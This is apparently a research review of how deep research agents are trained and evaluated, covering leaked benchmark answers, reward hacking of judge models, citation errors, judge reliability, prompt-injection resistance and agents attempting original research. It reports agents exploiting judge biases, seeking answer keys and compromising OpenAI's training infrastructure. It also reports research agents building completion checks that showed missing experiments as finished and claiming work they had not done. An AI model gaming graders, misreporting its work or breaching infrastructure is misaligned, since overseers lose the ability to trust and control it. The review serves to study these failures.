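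Medical tests have leaked more widely because exam-preparation websites reprint their questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. In the worst affected set, the agent came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions, and it usually adopted that answer within a turn or two, even if its reasoning had been leading to a different one.

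The team concludes that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate may be too high. It is probably the difference between the agent's score on all 149 of those questions (24.8%) and its score on the ones where its searches turned up no suspicious addresses (20.8%). But the agent found a page with the answer for only three of the questions, which together are worth two percentage points. The two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

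An agent may find a leaked answer it didn't need. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from a medical licensing exam, and it got 99% right. With search turned off, it got 97%, so the leaks can have added at most a couple of points, although the model might have memorised some of the answers it got right without search.

Blocking websites can't stop a model from using answers it has memorised. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching. They think this mostly reflects broad knowledge, but it means a model can guess an answer and search only to confirm it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of leakage. Some publicly released base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their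 input, and giving those questions no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Researchers who build an agent on such a model may unknowingly inherit the leaked answers.

Anthropic, too, reported in 2026 that one of its models had reached some BrowseComp answers in ways the test did not intend.

Blocking pages that contain test answers works only if the evaluator knows where those answers are. Pang and colleagues block sites known to host test data and any query or address that contains a benchmark's name, but this wouldn't catch an exam question posted on a forum. Restricting the agent to reputable sources isn't enough either, because a test's questions may come from those sources. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on the licensing exam, but its leakage rate was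 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles. A fixed collection of documents with the test material removed is safer, but it no longer tests how well an agent handles the live web.

### Is the model pursuing the score?

Most of this hacking can be explained as a by-product of selection during training. If answers with an extra disclaimer score slightly higher, training will make disclaimers more common, even if the model has no idea that a judge or a score exists. Calling all of it cheating suggests that the model is looking for ways to get a high score, which this explanation doesn't require.

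The planted biases provide the best evidence for this. Wang, Hao and colleagues looked at the first 60 training steps, before any hacking had begun, and calculated how closely each feature went with good answers. If $p$ is the share of good answers that have the feature and $q$ is the share of poor answers that have it, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers. If 10% of good answers and 17% of poor ones praised themselves, for example, the ratio would be about 0.54. On the instruction-following tasks, the results were:

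| Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Specific format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The model exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers, because training was then reinforcing the feature anyway. This is what we would expect if training selected for features the model happened to produce. A model that had worked out what its judge liked would have had no reason to wait until step 478 to praise itself, since it could do so 95% of the time when asked. Hacking never began in two of the eight combinations, perhaps because the model hardly ever produced the feature by chance.

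The attacking model in RubricArmor deliberately pursues a high score. It is told to get full marks with a bad answer, and it receives the rubric and a record of which earlier attempts worked. Mahmoud and colleagues' model received only the questions during training. The mix of judging mistakes it benefited from also hardly changed as training went on, which is weak evidence that it wasn't learning to exploit the weakness in the judge that would raise its score most.

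Leaked answers are harder to classify. An agent that searches for the wording of a medical question and lands on an exam-preparation site has done what it would do with any question. An agent that includes a benchmark's name in its query has treated the question as part of a test and looked for the answer key, which is closer to pursuing the score. Pang and colleagues' leak rates combine both kinds of behaviour. Even the second kind could be a product of selection, because if the answers to an agent's training questions were online, a reward based only on the final answer would reinforce searching for the answer key as much as any other successful search.

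Reward hacking can also make signs of agency misleading. An agent rewarded for its number of turns, as in *SearchArt*, might look persistent in its log when it is only adding unnecessary turns. Telling persistence from padding requires checking whether the later searches responded to what the earlier ones found.

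## Which parts of a finished report can be trusted?

Researchers have tested separate qualities of reports, from whether the cited pages exist to whether a report gives an expert what the task called for, because an overall score doesn't show which parts are reliable. Some of these qualities are much easier to check than others, so the results can also show whether agents do best on the ones developers can check.

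### How two benchmarks grade reports

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores a report's quality separately from its citations. Experts wrote its 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and the mix of topics follows that of about 44,000 research requests people made to a chatbot.

For quality, a judge model first decides how much coverage, depth, following instructions and readability should count for the task, and writes criteria for each. It then marks the report alongside a reference report on the same topic. If $T$ is the report's weighted mark and $R$ is the reference's, the score is

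$$S = 100 \times \frac{T}{T + R}$$

A report marked 6 scores 43 against a reference marked 8, and a report with the same mark as the reference scores 50. Du and colleagues use a reference because judges tended to give every report a high mark when they had nothing to compare it with.

Google's Deep Research, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reference reports, and the same model was the judge. Google's product came first in the 2025 results with 48.9, ahead of products from OpenAI (47.0), Perplexity (42.3) and xAI (40.2). We would expect a product to score near 50 against its own earlier reports, and the judge may also have favoured its own model's writing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured a score of 52.6 on the English tasks for AI-Q, an open system from NVIDIA that led the benchmark's ranking of open systems in May 2026.

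*DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark that Perplexity built from 100 real requests to its own deep research product. Its rubrics, based on expert knowledge, grade answers on accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Perplexity's product came first in the company's comparison with systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the tasks came from requests whose answers had left users dissatisfied, so the choice of tasks may not have helped Perplexity.

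Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a third-party leaderboard last updated in June 2026, has the newest DRACO scores. Claude Mythos 5 leads with 86.4%, followed by Claude Mythos Preview (83.6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (80.4%). Perplexity's best result is 70.5%. However, Anthropic used another Claude model to judge its own models, while Perplexity used Gemini 3 Pro. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic found that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. The judge alone could therefore account for the 16-point gap between Claude Mythos 5 and Perplexity.

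Rankings also differ between benchmarks. OpenAI's product beat Perplexity's in Du and colleagues' tests, and its o3 version also came out ahead in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark that measures how much relevant knowledge a report covers. The benchmarks also tested different versions of the products, so these results don't show which company's reports are better.

### Do the citations hold up?

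The easiest thing to check is whether a cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers that ten models wrote for DeepResearch Bench. If a link failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no saved copy, the paper counted the address as invented.

By this measure, 13.3% of the links from Google's 2025 product were invented, compared with 3.5% from OpenAI's. Google's reports averaged 113 links each, so about 15 per report led to pages that had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues call such estimates lower bounds, but the estimates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

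They also conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with a search tool (10.7% against 4.8%). But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's product, and OpenAI's product invented links less often than the ordinary models did on average. So the study is stronger evidence of a problem with one product than with deep research in general.

An agent can invent a web address because its citations are text the model writes. Rao and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes blends the patterns of several addresses it has read. A program could prevent this by allowing only addresses the agent has retrieved.

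Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line tool that tests links, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

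Whether a page supports the claim is harder to check, because someone has to read both. The results also depend heavily on the test:

| Product | Citations that support the claim (Du and colleagues) | Citations that fully support the claim (Fan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78% | 71% |
| Google | 81% | 55% |
| Perplexity | 90% | 56% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | not tested | 69% |

The second column comes from *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), whose judge could also mark a claim as partly supported. Perplexity came first in one test and close to last in the other. The tests used different questions, judges and scales, so a reader shouldn't rely on either ranking. But in both tests, a substantial share of the citations didn't adequately support their claims.

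These percentages ignore claims without citations, so a report could score well by citing only a few easy facts. Hirsch and colleagues also measured recall, the share of claims needing support that had it. On the English tasks, 87.6% of AI-Q's citations passed the precision check, but its recall was 64.5%. On a smaller sample of 20 tasks, recall was 58.7% for AI-Q and lower for two other open systems, MS-Agent (28.5%) and TrajectoryKit (7.1%). Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its internal notes instead of to sources, a software fault that should be easy to fix.

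### Are the claims true, and is anything missing?

A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong. A model can also state a true fact from its training that isn't on any page it retrieved. Most tests of "factuality" measure only whether claims match their sources.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked claims from the whole trajectory, including notes written before the report. Across six agents, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% cited the wrong page, although the agent had retrieved one that supported the claim. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the team chose 100 tasks that either had no answer or had led other agents to make many such errors.

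Half of these tasks test truth more directly because the correct response is known. There are 25 questions with an answer and 25 that have none, because the team changed a detail to make the conditions impossible to meet. Each agent had two tries, and one correct response was enough:

| Agent | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
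| xAI's Grok | 6 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| OpenAI | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Perplexity | 4 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 0 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Salesforce's open system | 0 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

Salesforce's system scored highest, with 20 of 50, but a program that always replied "no answer" would score 25. None of the agents was good at both recognizing unanswerable questions and answering the rest. This is consistent with rewards that are no higher for declining to answer than for guessing.

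Missing information is even harder to measure, because the grader needs to know what a complete report would contain. Fan and colleagues gave their judge no list of what each report should include, and it scored the four commercial products between 3.2 and 3.8 out of 4 for comprehensiveness. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had experts list what a good report on each of 50 difficult topics should include, and five deep research systems scored only 4.2 to 4.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request. The tasks and scales differ, but a judge without such a list may miss many of the gaps.

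Zhan and colleagues give two reasons reports are incomplete. One is that agents neglect parts of the request. OpenAI's agent took no step towards 4% of the conditions users set, compared with 19% for Google's and 28% for Salesforce's. The other is that agents leave out evidence they have found. The team grouped retrieved passages by meaning and compared similarly relevant groups. Agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones.

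In the physician's question, for example, if dozens of pages repeat an old classification of the gene variant and one recent laboratory study contradicts it, the agent may leave the study out. Ignoring an isolated source is sometimes sensible, since repetition can be a sign that a claim is reliable.

### Does the reasoning satisfy an expert?

Correct facts don't guarantee a sound argument. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) assesses a report's argument by how easily a reader can trace, understand and verify it. Its eight criteria include whether the report contradicts itself, whether it explains why the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether it mentions exceptions. For example, the physician's report might say that a drug suits this patient because it works in one type of patient cell, without giving any reason to think that patients respond as the cells do.

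Zhao and colleagues identify three common faults in the reports that lost comparisons. Some contradicted themselves, others used smooth transitions between ideas that had little connection, and many named a cause without explaining how it produced the effect. The team doesn't say what share of the reports had each fault. Ordinary language models wrote these reports from search results they were given, so the findings apply only indirectly to deep research agents.

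Han and colleagues tested deep research systems themselves. Experts turned questions from Humanity's Last Exam into requests for reports, and a judge model marked each report on 101 points. A separate program checked claims against their sources, including claims whose citation appeared in an earlier sentence. The table shows average scores out of 10 for Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the three models that the team tested both without search and as deep research systems.

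| Quality | Without search | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Support for claims and citations | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Amount and range of sources | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Format and style | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Structure | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Soundness of the analysis | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Fulfilling the request | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Deep research greatly improved the use of sources but made everything else in the table slightly worse. Han and colleagues suggest that a lot of outside information can make the problem and the argument less clear. Another possible explanation is that the models already knew much of what the reports needed, because the topics came from exam questions.

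Systems scored lowest on fulfilling the request, perhaps the closest of these scores to usefulness. Within that category, they did particularly badly at saying what they had left out and what they had assumed. But rating a report doesn't measure what happens when someone uses it. A test of usefulness might give one group of physicians the report and another a search engine, then compare the quality and speed of their decisions.

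### Where do the errors come from?

AI-Q uses separate agents to collect passages (the searcher), turn them into notes with citations (the researcher), and put together the final report (the orchestrator). To find out which agent introduced each error, Hirsch and colleagues took every sentence whose citations didn't support it and compared it with what the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had represented that material and its citations correctly, they repeated the test on the agent that had supplied it.

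They traced 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher. About 31% of all errors were hallucinations, statements that the agent's own input didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, so many of the faulty sentences reflected material the agent had received but had missing or incomplete citations.

The researcher was much less reliable than these shares suggest, because 70.8% of the sentences sampled from its notes contained a mistake, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Many faulty notes may never have reached the report. The method also works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so if the researcher invents a statistic and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

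Combining sources led to more mistakes than summarising them one at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of passages copied from a single document contained mistakes, compared with 62.0% of sentences summarising several documents. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the original passages instead of the researcher's notes. Separately, they added a sentence to its instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall by about 5 points, but chance may explain some of the gain, since there were 50 tasks and the standard errors were 3 to 4 points.

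Neither change affected AI-Q's quality score on DeepResearch Bench. TrajectoryKit is more worrying, because its quality score was competitive with MS-Agent's even though the sources supported only 7.1% of its claims. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. A high quality score is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust a report's facts.

Zhan and colleagues found that in OpenAI's and Google's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the run. This is compatible with the finding about AI-Q's orchestrator, because the teams studied different systems and only Zhan and colleagues looked specifically at errors that cause others. At most 1.8% of the agents' planned steps relied on an earlier hallucination, so most errors didn't send the research in a wrong direction.

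### How reliable are the judges?

Nearly all these results depend on judge models, so mistakes by the judges could account for some of them. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) objects that existing benchmarks for reports use subjective measures based on their creators' experience. The usual reply is that the judges agree with experts. This agreement is fairly good but varies with the instructions the judge receives.

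Han and colleagues compared five judge models with experts on 45 reports. Without detailed criteria, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' (1 would be perfect). Adding the 101-point checklist hardly changed this (0.64), but adding the experts' notes on each topic raised it to 0.73. The correlation between two experts was 0.81. Knowing what a good answer contains therefore seems to help judges much more than a longer checklist does.

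People also need guidance to judge reports consistently. When Zhao and colleagues asked annotators which of two reports had better logic, their agreement score without a rubric was 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rubric written for the specific pair of reports raised it to 0.71. Even with the rubric, annotators agreed least about whether a report contradicted itself (0.42). Judge models may therefore seem unreliable partly because they are asked questions that people also find hard to settle.

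Zhao and colleagues also tried to fool the judges by changing a report's appearance but not its logic, and adding length worked most consistently. OpenAI's o3 often failed to penalise missing steps in an argument, perhaps because it filled them in. This would be a serious flaw in a judge, since a reader might not be able to do the same.

Judges don't always prefer the longest report, though. In Fan and colleagues' test of four products, Google's reports were the longest, averaging about 9,200 tokens, but scored lowest for overall quality. Alibaba's Qwen product scored highest, but several members of the team work for Alibaba, and the team had adjusted its judge's instructions to match experts' opinions of Qwen's reports. On individual reports, the judge's quality scores still differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 points out of 4, more than the 0.61-point gap between the highest-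 and lowest-scoring products.

Judges are more useful for comparing average scores over many reports, where some of their random mistakes cancel out, than for deciding whether to trust a single report. *CompareDR* (2026), a newer benchmark with 40 tasks, includes human comparisons between reports on the same task, which could help show when judges choose differently from people.

### Do agents do best at what developers can check?

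If developers could train only the easily checked qualities well, reports should be weaker on qualities that are harder to check. Han and colleagues' scores partly fit this prediction. Deep research systems scored better on sources and citations than on analysis or fulfilling the request. Sources and citations were also the only qualities in the table on which these systems beat the same models without search.

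However, much of that improvement may come from access to the web rather than from training. Claude Opus 4.5 with an ordinary search tool scored 6.9 for the support of its claims, compared with 6.0 for its deep research version.

Format and style don't fit the prediction, because they are largely a matter of opinion and yet receive the highest marks. Language models are trained on a great deal of well-written text, so they can learn style by imitation before any training with rewards. The prediction makes more sense for skills that a model can't easily learn by imitation.

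Citations are the most important exception. They are among the easiest things to check, yet agents still cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim. The simplest explanation is that developers could have rewarded good citations but often didn't. Several open agents learned only from short answers and never produced citations, and Google doesn't mention rewarding accurate links in its published account.

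Rao and colleagues removed most dead links with a simple check and no further training, which supports this explanation. Citations also got worse when Shao and colleagues turned off the reward for them in training. Citation quality therefore seems to depend on whether developers check citations, either in training or in the finished product. The low marks for analysis are harder to interpret, because they could reflect weak rewards, the difficulty of the task, or judges who can't recognise a good argument.

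## Does the same training work beyond web research?

Deep research agents learned under unusually favourable conditions. Much of a report consists of facts that a judge model can check against a source in seconds. A search costs very little and does not alter the sources, so an agent that makes a mistake can search again. An attempt usually ends within minutes, and only the grader sees a bad report from a training run.

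These conditions matter because reinforcement learning needs many failed attempts. If graders had needed to wait six months after each of the 4,000 steps in Shao and colleagues' main run to judge the advice, the run would have taken 2,000 years instead of 70 days. And if the attempts had been emails to real clinics, the clinics would have received all the failed ones.

*SFR-DeepResearch* contrasts deep research agents, which can use their tools in almost any order, with agents for email or computer use, whose sequences of actions are "largely irreversible". An agent looking for clinical trials for the physician's patient can go back if it opens the wrong entry in a register, but it can't recall the patient's records once it has emailed them to the wrong clinic.

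Training for other kinds of work might let a system do more without supervision, or it might make the system better at judging what is worth doing. Evidence of one of these improvements doesn't establish the other.

### From reading to acting

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It combined deep research with Operator, an earlier product that could click and type in a web browser to book or buy things. The new agent could also run code and connect to a user's files.

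In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Edward Sun, one of the developers, says they trained ChatGPT Agent with the same reinforcement learning technique as o1. They gave the model all its tools on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), set it hard tasks, and rewarded it for completing them efficiently and correctly. They didn't tell it when to use which tool. For a restaurant booking, Sun expects it to read about restaurants in a fast text browser, then switch to a visual one to look at the food and find a free table.

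Sun thinks this training reliably improves a model at any task "as long as you can grade this task". His colleague Casey Chu adds that the model must already manage the basics before reinforcement learning begins. His team spent two or three years getting a model to that point on visual web pages. The basics probably matter because, as with search questions, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

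Acting also made training harder to run. Real websites went down or hit capacity limits, and some training runs failed. Chu guesses that the team needed thousands of virtual machines, while Sun says hundreds of thousands.

Side effects are a more serious difficulty. Isa Fulford, who also worked on deep research, points out that the older product could only read. The new one could do harm while completing a task, for instance by buying a hundred versions of an item to make sure the user was satisfied. A reward that only checked whether the user got a suitable item would give that attempt full marks.

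OpenAI therefore trained the model to ask the user before it does anything that affects the outside world, such as sending an email. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considers an underestimate because of faults in the test. It asked every time before completing a payment and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. A grader can easily check whether an agent stopped before paying, but it is harder to check whether the purchase was a good idea, and the confirmation leaves that judgement to the user.

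Prompt injections, the instructions that attackers hide in web pages, are also more dangerous for an agent that can act and has access to a user's files. OpenAI trained the model to ignore such instructions and tested it without the product's other defences:

| Attack | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator (o3 version) resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempts to steal data, text browser | 99.5% | not tested |
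| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Getting the agent to fetch data and send it out | 67% | 75% |

The new agent was worse than its predecessor at resisting the most active kind of theft. OpenAI added protections that don't depend on the model's judgement, including a monitor that looks for suspicious activity and a "watch mode" that pauses the agent if the user leaves while it is logged in to an email or bank account. At launch, OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and restricted what the agent's code could do online. These figures are from 2025, and later models may be harder to fool.

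Training agents to take actions can itself cause harm. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

ChatGPT agent is good evidence that the training method can extend from reading to acting, at least for tasks whose results someone can grade. It is much weaker evidence of better judgement, because the developers had to add many rules about when the agent must stop or ask.

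### From reviewing to original research

A deep research report summarises what other people have found, while original research has to produce a new finding. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the two papers' authors graded the results.

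Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and rented processors for experiments. The authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

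The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but they rejected these after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. One agent planned to explore for at least 36 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, though both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

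These agents showed only some of the markers of agency. They chose their own steps, delegated work and persisted through technical failures, but they were bad at changing a failing plan and deciding when to stop. Persistence at engineering may be easier to train because an agent can see whether a program runs, but it gets no such clear signal when its research question needs a different approach.

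Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide the missing reward, because the AI reviewers recognised many of the faults that the human experts criticised. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers have good judgement or would reject any paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent built and published an iPhone app with just two errors. This suggests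 that the number of steps was not the main obstacle for the research agents.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own count, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this figure as measuring how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

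Even so, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI measured success with an AI classifier, only on tasks where it could establish the outcome, so the figures are weak evidence about work that is hard to grade. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI's claim is about carrying out a defined task, so it is compatible with the two rejected papers, which failed mostly on deciding what to do.

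### Newer models and the same weakness

Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents received all these conditions in advance and had no time limit. Each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met every condition.

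Most of the papers failed on honesty and accuracy, so their scientific merit didn't need to be considered. In 114 papers, the judge model found at least one problem, such as a number that contradicted the records or a claim about work the agent hadn't done. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents misrepresented results in the final papers, but they were looking for attempts to make a paper more convincing. The stricter test also counted mismatches between a paper and its code, which can be careless mistakes.

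The newer models were more reliable. All 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers failed the integrity check, compared with 11 for Claude Opus 5.5 and four for GPT-6 Astra. Astra was also the judge, so its lead may partly reflect bias towards its own papers, though such bias wouldn't explain why they also failed overall. The all-or-nothing standard also hides some progress. Astra's papers met 84% of the scientific and practical requirements on average, and four of the 15 met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success.

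Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found that agents accepted weak checks of their own work in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned experiments at two settings but scheduled some of them at only one. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed all 41 experiments as finished when four were missing. In 34 runs, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it.

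*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tests judgement more directly. Six models read recent papers on language processing, and each proposed five small experiments per paper. They predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, then ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Separate agents attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three other model instances judged the results.

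The agents proposed 194 experiments that turned out to be sound, valuable and new. But the study found no evidence that an agent's top choice was better than the first experiment it wrote down. Searching and reading also didn't make an agent's predictions measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. The study used only seven papers and had no human judges, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

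This kind of judgement might still be trainable, because each experiment had to finish within 45 minutes. A developer could reward a model for accurate predictions almost as quickly as for a correct search answer. Rewarding a plan before anyone carries it out is riskier. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) rewards plans using rubrics that a model extracts from scientific papers. A rubric can check that a plan includes a sensible control group, but not that the experiment will find anything. Kanke cites a comparison in which experts rated AI systems' research ideas as more novel than people's, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

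### Law, medicine, finance and consulting

Professional work includes both facts that a grader can check immediately and decisions whose results take much longer to appear. The table roughly separates the two.

| Field | What a grader can check at once | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether a cited statute exists; whether a prediction matches a past judgment | Whether advice holds up in a new dispute: months or years |
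| Medicine | Whether advice follows a guideline or meets experts' criteria | Whether the patient does better: days to years |
| Finance | Whether figures match company accounts and the calculations are correct | Whether a forecast or investment works out: often months or years |
| Consulting | Whether market figures match their sources | Whether the recommendation helped the client: often years, with no way to observe the alternative |

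Legal researchers have already built rewards from things a grader can check immediately. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains an agent to predict court judgments using four collections of legal material. It scores each search against one of 12 rubrics, chosen according to the tool used and the legal issue, and adds a reward for the final outcome. An attempt with no searches gets nothing from the rubrics, so training directly encourages the agent to search. Scoring each search is close to Ought's proposal to judge individual steps. However, an agent that predicts court judgments well won't necessarily give clients good advice.

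*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write better legal answers in Chinese, but not to act more autonomously. A program scores the style of each answer by comparing it with real court documents. A judge model scores whether the answer covers the right people, facts, statutes and conclusions. Either a program or a judge model scores the reasoning, depending on whether the task prescribes its steps. Training improved style, coverage and reasoning, but the measures of improvement were closely tied to the rewards used in training.

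Their results also show that specialist rewards aren't always better. When graders picked the best answer from several models' attempts, the chosen answers averaged 66.3 for legal content with the team's specialised grader and 68.0 with a general-purpose one. The criteria are also difficult to combine, because adding up points would treat a missing conclusion and a missing extra as the same kind of fault. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sorts legal criteria into essential points, optional extras, errors that lose marks, and conditions that determine whether another criterion applies.

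In medicine, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by estimating an answer's overall quality from the pattern of criteria it meets. Their small model scored an average of 1.7 points higher across medical and other tests than one trained with a standard method. That is a gain in meeting criteria, which can come with more false claims, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model. Neither result shows whether patients would be better off.

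The Agents' Last Exam gives some idea of how much finance and consulting work a grader can check. Dawn Song's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *AI #172*, describes tasks from 55 occupations, built from real projects that experts had completed and converted to objective grading. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates of about 23% for Claude Fable 5, counting only the tasks it answered itself, and 24% for GPT-5.5. The exam only tests models, but developers could train them on similar tasks, using the grades as rewards. Converting projects to objective grading probably favours the parts with a definite result, such as a financial model, over the decision the client makes with it.

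Developers could avoid waiting years for results by training agents on past decisions. A company's 2023 sales are already on record, so a program can immediately score a forecast made from documents published before 2023. But developers would have to keep the agent from searching later pages, and the model may have already learned the figures in earlier training. Past records also show only what followed the decision a company made, so a grader can't use them to determine whether a different recommendation would have worked better.
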